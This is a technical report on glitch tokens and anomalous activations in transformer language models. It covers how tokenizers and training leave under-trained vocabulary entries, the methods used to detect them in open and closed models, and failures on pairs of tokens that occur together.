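# Unwanted activations from particular token combinations in transformer language models

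## How text becomes activations, and when an activation counts as unwanted

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model turns those numbers into long lists of values, called activations, and uses them to compute a score for every token that could come next.

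Nearly all token sequences pass through this process without trouble, but some cause failures. In early 2023, users who asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" got back the word "distribute". Researchers call a vocabulary entry like this a glitch token because it makes the model fail simple tasks about the entry itself. Some studies test only repetition, while *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also tests spelling and counting characters. Other failures need two particular tokens side by side, or a very long run of the same word. A reader would not expect any of these failures from the text alone, so the cause has to lie somewhere between the text and the output.

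### From characters to token numbers

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build a vocabulary, BPE finds the most frequent adjacent pair of units in a large sample of text, joins the pair into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each join is a merge rule, and earlier rules have priority over later ones. To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from the smallest units (often single bytes) and repeatedly applies the highest-priority rule that fits, at the leftmost place where it fits, until no rule fits.

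*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) works through the string "abcbcab" with four rules, which in order of priority are a+b, a+bc, b+c and ab+c.

| Rule applied | Units after the merge |
|---|---|
| (start) | a, b, c, b, c, a, b |
| a+b | ab, c, b, c, a, b |
| a+b | ab, c, b, c, ab |
| b+c | ab, c, bc, ab |
| ab+c | abc, bc, ab |

Suppose the vocabulary numbers its entries a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, ab = 3, bc = 4 and abc = 5. Text split into abc, bc and ab then reaches the model only as the numbers 5, 4, 3. These numbers don't encode spelling, so the model can learn only from training that tokens 5 and 3 begin with the same letter. Spelling tests are therefore a fair way to find out how well the model learned an entry.

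The tokenizer never applied the rule a+bc, although that rule would also have produced "abc". The same text could also be split into a, bc, bc, ab, or the numbers 0, 4, 4, 3, but this tokenizer never produces that sequence. The sequence it produces is the canonical tokenization. Tang and colleagues call the alternatives equivalent tokenizations because they decode to the same bytes, but the model computes different activations from them.

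Real vocabularies are much larger than the toy example's. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, and the *gpt-oss* model card lists 201,088 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's open-weight models. A plain English letter takes one byte, but characters in many other scripts take two or more, so a merge can stop in the middle of a character. This produces an incomplete token, which contains stray bytes that form a character only together with a neighbouring token.

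Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. Land and Bartolo point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller dataset. A string can therefore be common enough in that dataset to get its own vocabulary entry but almost absent from the data used to train the model.

### From token numbers to output scores

Each token number is the index of a row in a table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$. That row is the token's embedding, a learned vector of $d$ values ($d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2). The string above gives three embeddings, one each for "abc", "bc" and "ab".

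Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the rest of the computation as a series of additions. At each token position $i$ there is a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer $l$ adds to it twice, once from attention and once from a small feedforward network, the MLP:

$$x_i^{mid} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{mid})$$

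Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head at position $i$ computes a weight for each position $j$ up to and including its own,

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

and then adds up the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight and by further learned matrices. ($W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned too, and $d_k$ is the size of the vectors they produce.) Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. At the token "ab" a head might put 0.7 on "abc", 0.2 on "bc" and 0.1 on "ab" itself. It can't put zero on everything. The weight has to go somewhere, even when no earlier position holds anything useful.

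The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons $u$ takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its own input weights, passes the result through a curve $g$, and adds its own output vector in proportion:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x\cdot w_u^{in})\; w_u^{out}$$

The input to $g$ is the neuron's pre-activation. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also multiply each output of $g$ by a second learned projection of $x$, but the principle is the same.

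Current models normalize the vector before attention and again before the MLP. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its values and multiplies it by a learned scale. After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at the final position $n$ by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The product $x_n^L W_U$ is a list of scores, or logits, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

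### Negative values and harmful effects

"Negative activation" can mean two things, and only one of them is a fault.

The harmless meaning is a value below zero. Older networks often used a curve called ReLU, which replaces every negative pre-activation with zero. Transformers mostly use smoother curves such as GELU, which multiplies $x$ by the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, described it as weighting inputs by magnitude where ReLU gates them by sign. A pre-activation of −1 comes out as about −0.16, and one of −4 as practically zero. (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of individual neurons, often plots the values before GELU for this reason: afterwards the strongly negative ones pile up in one spike.)

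Models use their negative pre-activations. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doing it to 1% sharply lowered scores on two grammar tests. To raise Mistral's perplexity as much using the least unusual neurons, they had to zero the negative pre-activations of about half the neurons in every layer, which left grammar largely intact but harmed other abilities. In Llama, the same kind of control raised error on eight reasoning and comprehension tests by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the 1% of unusual neurons. Deleting all of a model's negative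 pre-activations to clean it up would therefore damage both its grammar and its other abilities.

Output scores can also be negative for good reason. Land and Bartolo note that models learn during training to give highly negative logits to tokens that are never the right prediction. This behaviour is correct unless a user asks for one of those tokens.

In this report, an activation is unwanted if it lies far from the activations of comparable inputs and contributes to a wrong or unintended output. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the other. An unwanted activation can be positive or negative, because "unwanted" refers to its harmful effect.

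### How the SolidGoldMagikarp tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the classic examples by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model that shares GPT-2's tokenizer. Tokens with related meanings tended to cluster together. But when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same few strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and these had nothing to do with the clusters. Many of them lay close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

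They found little explanation in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave bewildering answers. They then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand doubtful cases in lists of fifty, which left 374. About 133 of these were "truly weird" and produced stalling, insults or unrelated words. The other 241 were "merely confused", mostly fragments of familiar words such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

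Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the vocabulary came from raw web text (online shops' back ends, Reddit threads, logs from gaming platforms) and that OpenAI had curated the training text more heavily, so some entries almost never appeared in training. Land and Bartolo later found support for this guess in OLMo, a model with public training data, where measurements on the embeddings closely tracked how often each token had occurred. The problem also affects models newer than GPT-3. Tang and colleagues found failing entries in all ten open models they tested, including Qwen3.8-27B from 2026.

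### What makes an activation unexpected

An activation is unusual only in comparison with others. Whether a vector of length 125 is unusual depends on the normal lengths at that layer, at that position and after those words. The comparison therefore needs matched inputs, which differ from the suspect input as little as possible apart from what is being tested.

Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Take a fixed sentence with one open slot, put 1,000 ordinary tokens into the slot in turn, and record the norm (the length) of the residual-stream vector at that position after layer 10. Suppose the norms average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. The suspect token gives 125. Then

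$$z = \frac{\lVert x\rVert - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{125-80}{5} = 9$$

so it lies nine standard deviations above the mean. A norm of 35 would be just as suspicious, at −9. The cutoff matters more than it might seem: if norms followed a bell curve exactly, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag over 500 perfectly ordinary tokens in a vocabulary of 200,000.

Position matters too. The first token of a text commonly acts as an attention sink, drawing much attention regardless of its content, so comparing the first position with the twentieth would make this common effect look like an anomaly. Norm is also a crude summary, since two vectors of equal length can point in opposite directions. Distances and angles between vectors capture some of the differences that norm does not.

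A rule that identifies odd tokens by their distance from the centroid can fail on another model. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports these distances for three models. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.003 from the centroid and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away, about a sixteenth of the average. (The paper gives no standard deviations, so a proper $z$ can't be calculated.) In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the odd tokens are instead among the farthest from the centroid, at around 3.3 compared with an average of 1.84, and the closest tokens include " It", " That" and " There". A detector tuned on GPT-J to flag tokens near the centroid would therefore flag some of the most common English words in GPT2-xl.

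These are distances between embeddings, before any layer has run, but the deviation seems to persist deeper in the model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes GlitchProber, a 2024 detector, as relying on the finding that glitch tokens shift both attention patterns and the values in middle layers.

A control can often match the original text more closely than one with a swapped word. Tang and colleagues compare "fortawesome", a glitch token, with "fort awesome", which splits into normal tokens. The model describes the first as a fort-building game and the second as an icon library. The added space still changes the text slightly. Equivalent tokenizations avoid this because the bytes are identical and only the token numbers differ. They are hard to improve on as a control, though they aren't perfect, because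 splitting one token into three moves everything after it along by two positions.

### Strange activations and wrong outputs can come apart

A strange activation often does no harm. Rumbelow and Watkins gave models three examples of copying and then an odd token to copy. GPT2-xl copied 43 of 85 such tokens correctly, even though they lie at the edge of its embedding space, and GPT-J copied 17. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 OLMo tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious. They counted a token as a failure if the model gave it a probability below 1% even in prompts built to elicit it, and only 175 failed. Across the models they examined, typically between 5% and 50% of the tested tokens failed.

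There are several reasons for this. RMSNorm cancels a vector's overall length, so the next block computes the same thing from two vectors that point the same way, even if one is ten times as long. Length still has some influence, because what the block adds turns a short vector further than a long one. Other components may make up for a faulty one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), removing single neurons that responded to particular facts had very little effect, perhaps because the model had computed the fact earlier or because other neurons did the same job. Some strange embeddings are never used. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, counted about 936 entries in gpt-oss with very small norms, around 2. They are reserved special tokens and certain raw bytes, some of which cannot occur in valid text.

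A model can also fail at a task when its activations are normal. In the same copying test, GPT2-small failed on 18 of 100 random English words, probably mainly because the model is small rather than because of the words themselves. Among the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues detected, 15% to 29% in each model failed only at counting characters. A token number doesn't encode spelling, so a model could easily fail that task with normal activations.

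A case that is harder to classify comes from *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), which reported that the phrase "see the below", followed by a dash on its own line, made Claude Opus 5 produce long and unrelated replies. Every word in the phrase is common. Hruss thinks the model treats it as an unfinished prompt and continues it. If so, the output is unwanted, but no unusual token caused it. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Opus 5, and for GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition. Neither source identifies a faulty vocabulary entry, so the evidence for glitch tokens is much weaker in the newest closed models than in the open ones.

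Only an intervention can connect the two conditions. One changes the suspicious activation, leaves everything else alone, and looks at whether the output recovers.

### Which sequences to compare with what

The right comparison depends on the kind of sequence. For a single under-trained token (one the model barely learned), it is enough to substitute other tokens at the same position or to spell the same string with smaller tokens.

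A fault can come from a pair of tokens rather than from either token alone. Incomplete tokens can work normally in their usual contexts but fail in an improbable bigram, a pair that the tokenizer permits but that ordinary text almost never contains. The useful control here is to keep each token and change its neighbour.

In a long repetition, the token may be ordinary and only the number of copies unusual. After enough copies, a later position can take on the internal state normally found at the start of a text. The relevant comparison is then between ten copies and a thousand, or between a thousand copies of one word and a thousand varied words.

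Combinations of unrelated words are the hardest to test. A model represents many properties of its input as directions in activation space, called features. It stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so the directions overlap. Several words can therefore each add a little to a feature that is unrelated to any of them. Each word and each pair then looks normal, and the problem appears only when the full combination is compared with a matched input that leaves out one word.

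## Finding single tokens that the model barely learned

When a single under-trained token causes a failure, the neighbouring words hardly matter. Developers need to identify such tokens, which is difficult because a vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries and most of them work properly.

### Why vocabularies contain such tokens

Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they train the model on, and Land and Bartolo's results come close to a natural experiment on how much this matters. The open models GPT-NeoX and Pythia learned from the Pile, a public text collection, and use a tokenizer built from it. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model, 10 failed in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia. OLMo v1.7 has nearly the same vocabulary but learned from other text, and about 175 of its 993 failed. The models differ in other ways too, but the vocabulary alone can't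 explain the gap.

The same pattern appears in models that use GPT-2's vocabulary. In GPT2-xl, 67 of 999 suspect tokens failed, compared with 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, which were both trained on different data from GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed failures in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

A single document can be enough to create a vocabulary entry, because BPE counts a pair's total occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. Land and Bartolo traced some of the odd entries in StarCoder2, a code model, to their origin, which they could do because its tokenizer data is public. Several long entries came from a single document that illustrated variable lengths in Java by repeating a string of "Lorem ipsum" words without spaces. Others, such as "Ostschwizertütsch", came from one file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect.

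BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. To build " TheNitromeFan", it first had to build " TheNitrome", and the shorter entry remained after the merge. The tokenizer joins the two parts whenever "Fan" follows, so " TheNitrome" appears as a token only in the rare texts where something else follows. The two entries' numbers in GPT-2, 42,089 and 42,090, are consistent with this, since they mean that BPE learned one rule immediately after the other. Fragments can appear even when the tokenizer and model learn from the same data. The most consistent failure in GPT-NeoX was "FFIRMED", presumably left over from "AFFIRMED".

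In GPT-2, the tokens for all ASCII control characters except the newline also look untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. This is probably because the training text went through a cleaning step that users' input does not.

### What training does to a token that never appears

A token has an input embedding, which the model reads, and an output embedding, which it uses to compute the token's score. Training updates the two very differently.

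Take the output side first. If the final vector at some position is $x$ and the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, one step of plain gradient descent changes the output embedding $w_v$ by

$$\Delta w_v = -\eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, $y_v$ is always 0, so every step subtracts a small multiple of $x$. All untrained tokens lose multiples of the same vectors and therefore drift in roughly the same direction, away from the model's average final vector. Multiplying a typical $x$ by such an embedding gives a very negative score. As the score falls, $p_v$ approaches zero and the drift slows down. (Optimizers used in practice rescale the steps, but the tendency is the same.)

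The input embedding gets no such push when the token is missing from a batch of training text, because the prediction error doesn't depend on that embedding. Only weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights, can then change it. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99997, so about 5% of its original length remains after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its starting value, which is usually small as well.

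The embedding norm of an untrained token therefore depends on how developers apply weight decay. OLMo v1.7 applies it to the embeddings, so its untrained tokens have norms close to zero. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay shrinks only the weights used in the current step, so untrained tokens have norms that are low but not near zero. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to work from its output embeddings.

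Some models use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, which is called tying the embeddings. In these models, the drift on the output side also moves the input embedding, so a small norm no longer marks an untrained token. This probably explains why the odd tokens lie near the centroid in GPT-J, which has separate matrices, but far from it in GPT2-xl, which has tied embeddings.

### Ranking the suspects and checking them

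In 2024 Land and Bartolo turned these tendencies into a search procedure and ran it on two dozen open models.

Land and Bartolo begin by removing entries they can't test. Their program decodes each token to text and encodes the text again. If a different token number comes back, the token is unreachable, meaning no ordinary text produces it. Cohere's Command R models had over 1,400 such entries, all emoji added by hand. Unreachable tokens may well be untrained, but a user can't trigger them by typing. Land and Bartolo also set aside incomplete tokens, because nobody can write a prompt around part of a character.

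The remaining tokens then get a rank. In models with separate matrices, the tokens with the smallest input norms come first. In models with tied embeddings, the procedure needs a few reference tokens that are certainly untrained. Placeholder entries reserved for future use will do, and so will the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Averaging their output embeddings gives a reference vector $u$, and the suspicion attached to token $i$ depends on its cosine distance from $u$:

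$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

Suppose the reference is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. For a token at $(0.3, 0.4)$, the dot product is $0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5$ and the token's length is 0.5, so the distance is $1 - 0.5/0.5 = 0$. The token points in the same direction as the unused tokens, which makes it a strong candidate for a barely learned token, even though it is only half as long as the reference. For a token at $(0.8, -0.6)$, the dot product is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$ and the distance is 1, so the token is perpendicular to the direction of the unused tokens.

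Land and Bartolo also tried more elaborate measures, such as subtracting the average of all embeddings first, but gained little. In OLMo, five measures each led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens. The choice mattered more in Gemma 2B, whose embeddings closely resemble one another, but no measure was consistently best.

A high rank only suggests that the model barely learned a token, so the last step tests each token in the top 2% with three prompts that practically force a normal token to appear in the output. One prompt shows about twenty examples of exact copying, another leads the model to quote a phrase while saying that the phrase has no known meaning, and the third is the token repeated several times. The token fails if its probability stays below 1% at each of the first three output positions in all three prompts.

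To see what the 2% cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo ran the same test on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo. They found 191 failures, including the 175 they had already found among the top 993 tokens. The other 48,582 tokens contained only 16. A developer with access to OLMo's weights could therefore use the ranking to find 92% of the failures by testing 2% of the tokens.

The test can still miss barely learned tokens. A token passes if the model can produce it after twenty examples, although the model may well fail when a user mentions the token only once. The test can also flag tokens that were included in training. Jamba, a model that mixes transformer layers with another design, never gave its start-of-text marker a probability above about one in a hundred million, although the embeddings clearly show that training included the marker. The marker only ever appears in the input, so training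 doesn't teach the model to produce it.

gpt-oss poses a more serious problem for the ranking. Besides the unused entries with very small norms, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a set of odd tokens with unusually *high* norms, including Chinese spam and adult-site phrases, the name of a Bangkok district with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, and the Thai for "today's football analysis". They lie far from the average embedding and resemble one another more than ordinary tokens do. If training had never updated them, weight decay should have shrunk them like the rest, and Finke leaves open why it didn't. One reader objected that many influences affect the norm and that only ablations could settle the matter. A search that starts from the smallest norms would reach these tokens last, so it makes sense to inspect the largest norms too.

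### Searching by clusters and by gradients

Other detectors try to avoid both testing every token and relying on a fixed ranking. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GlitchHunter, which uses the observation that glitch tokens tend to lie near one another in embedding space. The program builds a graph by linking each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the graph into clusters and tests for glitch tokens within each cluster. It then rebuilds the graph from the clusters that contained glitch tokens and repeats the process until nothing changes.

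This cut queries by 73% and running time by 80% compared with testing every token, which typically took more than a week according to Li and colleagues. Precision reached 99.44%, so a token that GlitchHunter flags is very likely a real glitch token. But average recall was only 63.20%, so it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens, presumably including many that had no faulty neighbours. GlitchHunter is therefore useful for collecting examples quickly but can't show that a vocabulary has no glitch tokens.

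GlitchMiner, which Wu, Gao and colleagues published in 2026, uses gradients instead. A search of this kind generally puts a token into a prompt, computes a score that rises when the model does badly, and uses the gradient to find the direction in which moving the token's embedding would raise the score fastest. The search can only test real tokens, so it picks one whose embedding lies roughly in that direction, tests it, and repeats the process from there. This requires access to the model's weights, as GlitchHunter does. Tang and colleagues group GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's method because both test whether the model can repeat a token, so a token that the model can copy but not spell would count as normal.

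### Testing every entry, and why the counts disagree

Exhaustive testing has since become practical. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests that adds more varied prompts to the earlier repetition, spelling and length tasks. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models. A repetition must match byte for byte, and an entry counts as a glitch token if the model fails any one of the three tasks.

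By this standard, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of each vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%. Most of the difference must come from the tests, because vocabularies did not get twenty times worse in two years and Mistral-7B is an old model.

An appendix to *GlitchPatch* helps to separate the causes, because it recounts the same results under stricter definitions. These are the rates for six of the ten models, as a share of the vocabulary:

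| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |

The length task is the easiest to discount. Token numbers don't encode spelling, so a 14-character piece of code is surely harder to count than "cat" even when the activations for both are ordinary. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes. This suggests that the failures belong to particular tokens and not just to a general weakness at counting, but it doesn't rule out that those tokens are simply harder to count.

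Dropping the length task still leaves 9.5% to 13.8%, and dropping spelling as well leaves 6.8% to 9.6% across the ten models. Different definitions therefore explain only part of the gap. For example, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 failures in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of its vocabulary, while 11,733 entries failed at repetition alone in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

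The two repetition tests are very different, however:

- Land and Bartolo give the model many chances. A token passes if its probability reaches 1% anywhere in three heavily repetitive prompts. GlitchQuiz asks once, lets the model write its most probable answer, and requires every byte to match.
- Models often return a token without its leading space, even when they know it well. Land and Bartolo varied their prompts to allow for this, while an exact byte match would count it as a failure.
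- *GlitchPatch* covers the whole vocabulary, including incomplete tokens. Land and Bartolo leave those out and test only the top 2% of the rest, so their rate could never exceed 2%. This ceiling may matter for a model like Qwen1.5 32B, where 2,450 of 2,966 suspects failed. It made little difference in OLMo, where testing everything raised the count only from 175 to 191.

How much each difference contributes is unknown. Running both tests on the same checkpoint would answer the question fairly cheaply.

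There is also good reason to doubt that under-training causes most of the failures in the broader counts. Li and colleagues found 7,895 glitch tokens in three vocabularies totalling 182,517 entries, or 4.3%. In three widely used collections of chat and instruction data, these tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the running text, averaged over the models. They take this to mean that the problem is common in practice, but it also means that many of the tokens can't be rare. Their examples include "doesn", the first part of every "doesn't", which the open model Vicuna-13B spelled "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n", and "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 spelled "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". The prompt asked for hyphens between the letters, and the word "hyphens" seems to have got mixed into the answer. They also counted it as a glitch symptom when GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, which was a result of safety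 training and not of a poorly learned embedding.

The number of failures also depends on the model's ability. In the table, the larger Llama and the larger Gemma fail on fewer entries than the smaller models with the same vocabulary, and the difference is greatest when counting is included. The strict test also shows an effect of size, with Land and Bartolo confirming 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B but only 800 in Gemma 7B. Models that share a tokenizer can also fail on different tokens. Li and colleagues put the similarity between the sets of glitch tokens in Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B at only 34%. A list of bad tokens for one model therefore provides only candidates to test in related models.

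Some evidence still supports the broad definition. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 detected tokens in each of five models and tested the models on three realistic tasks: answering a question about an entity, copying text verbatim and completing a code identifier. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. This suggests that GlitchQuiz failures matter outside the quiz, but how strongly it supports the definition depends on how often the models fail the same tasks with normal tokens.

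The broad tests are therefore better for finding entries that will cause errors in a product, preferably with tasks that resemble the product. The embedding ranking and the strict test are better evidence of which entries training barely touched, and they usually identify less than 1% of the vocabulary. Neither approach measures activations beyond the embeddings. GlitchProber, a detector from 2024, does measure them, so it belongs with the methods for tracing a failure through the layers.

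### What outsiders can test on closed models

Researchers without access to a closed model's weights can't rank its embeddings, but they can find candidate tokens in other ways. If an open model uses the same tokenizer, they can start with that model's under-trained tokens. If only the tokenizer is public, they can look for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since these are probably BPE fragments.

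In 2024, Land and Bartolo put the suspect strings into a Python list of supposed passwords and asked the model to place each one on a separate line without changing it. This code format produced fewer false alarms than a plain request to repeat something. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings, such as " ForCanBeConverted", and afterwards couldn't distinguish their wrong output from the original. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with a leak suggesting that it was derived from Llama 2. Some fragments caused errors in Claude 2.1 but none did in Claude 3, for which Anthropic had apparently changed the tokenizer.

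A tester also needs to check that the prompt contains the token being tested. Entries such as "$PostalCodesNL" break into different tokens if a space precedes them, and copying those tokens correctly doesn't show that the model learned the original one.

The best evidence on a more recent closed model also comes from borrowing an open model's embeddings. According to the gpt-oss model card, its tokenizer extends the one that OpenAI used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that GPT-5 shares it too. Finke could therefore use the gpt-oss embeddings to choose candidate tokens and test them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word "ауааԥсыра" ("population"), GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have seen the token just often enough in training to learn roughly what it means, since a token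 it had never seen would be unlikely to produce a word with such a similar meaning.

Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked OpenAI's models four times each to translate them and name the language. The models recognised some tokens reliably and others never. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly, so the strings are not unreasonably difficult. Recognition correlated moderately with the number of search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), as one would expect if it depends on how often a string appeared in training, although GitHub need not have been the source of the training data.

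For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, the evidence comes from users' reports. One reader who tried the "see the below" prompt from *Opus 5 Glitch Text* saw the strange behaviour about 70% of the time after changing the prompt. Another failed to reproduce it in more than 30 attempts in Anthropic's chat app, then succeeded through the API. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had patched the app or that it treated accounts differently.

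A larger test of a related effect suggests a cause other than under-trained tokens. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things blog, 2026) reports 1,369 API calls in which Opus 5 received little more than a piece of Markdown formatting. Replies averaged 1,849 tokens for a bare "##" and 1,326 for "---", and were often complete stories or essays. When sent "--", which has no function in Markdown, the model mostly said that the message looked empty. When the input ended partway through a document header, at the word "post", some replies continued it to "post_id" or "post_title".

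Both "##" and "---" must be among the most common strings in any collection of web text and code, so the model almost certainly learned them. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), "---" produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. With a system prompt that described a conversation with a user, it did so in none of 24. Only the context changed, while the input token and its embedding stayed the same. This fits Hruss's guess about an unfinished prompt. These results should be treated with some caution because they come from a personal blog, and Opus 5 itself ran most of the study and drafted the analysis.

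The endless repetition in the GPT-6 bug report could also have occurred without a faulty token. In one run described by Austin's Nerdy Things, Opus 5 drafted a suitable reply to a practically empty message, then wrote "Done.", "Final." and "Answer." dozens of times before it stopped. The GPT-6 report would be evidence of an under-trained token only if someone identified the vocabulary entry responsible and showed that the loop disappears when the same text is split into smaller tokens.

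## Finding pairs of tokens that fail together

Testing tokens one at a time can't reveal a failure that needs two particular tokens side by side, and testing every pair isn't practical. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 entries gives about 16.4 billion ordered pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 entries give about 62 billion. At 1,000 prompts per second, testing each Llama pair once would take 190 days, and testing each combination of three tokens once would take about 67,000 years. Anyone looking for bad pairs therefore needs a reason to suspect particular ones.

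The tokenizer never produces some pairs, such as " TheNitrome" followed by "Fan", because it always joins them. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), a token sequence is canonical, meaning that the tokenizer would produce it, if every adjacent pair in it is allowed. The model can still generate pairs that the tokenizer wouldn't, and it receives them as input as it continues writing. For example, GPT-2 models sometimes write "normal" and "ized" as two tokens, although the tokenizer would produce "normalized".

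### How a model joins tokens into a word

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, which the model has to combine before it can use the word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early example in which researchers found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word at the position of its last token. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using only the last token's activation, but with only 61% accuracy using the second-to-last token's, so the difference appears once the word is complete. They then inserted the last token's activation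 into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from the best layers, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, but for 22.6% of multi-token words no layer worked.

The model can fail to join two pieces into a word even when both pieces are common. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split each in two. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last piece and the activation for the unsplit word, where 1 means the same direction. "po" + "or" scored 0.91, but "err" + "or" scored 0.48. Testing "or" alone would not reveal the problem, because the token works when paired with "po".

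When the similarity score is low, the model's predictions usually go wrong too. The model's top prediction is "in" after both "shown" and "sh" + "own", but it is "ights" after "show" + "n", as if the "n" had started the word "nights". The top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and in 24% among the lowest fifth.

To find out where the model joins the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They copied from a successful split into a failed one and measured how much of the gap to the successful word this closed. For pairs with the same last piece, such as "poor" and "error", copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, compared with only about 6% in a similar test on ordinary phrases such as "the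 cat" and "a cat". For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying that layer's attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%.

Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested. In the six models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to relative positions, this process was mostly complete within the first few layers for a two-piece word. In models with learned absolute positions, it took five to ten layers.

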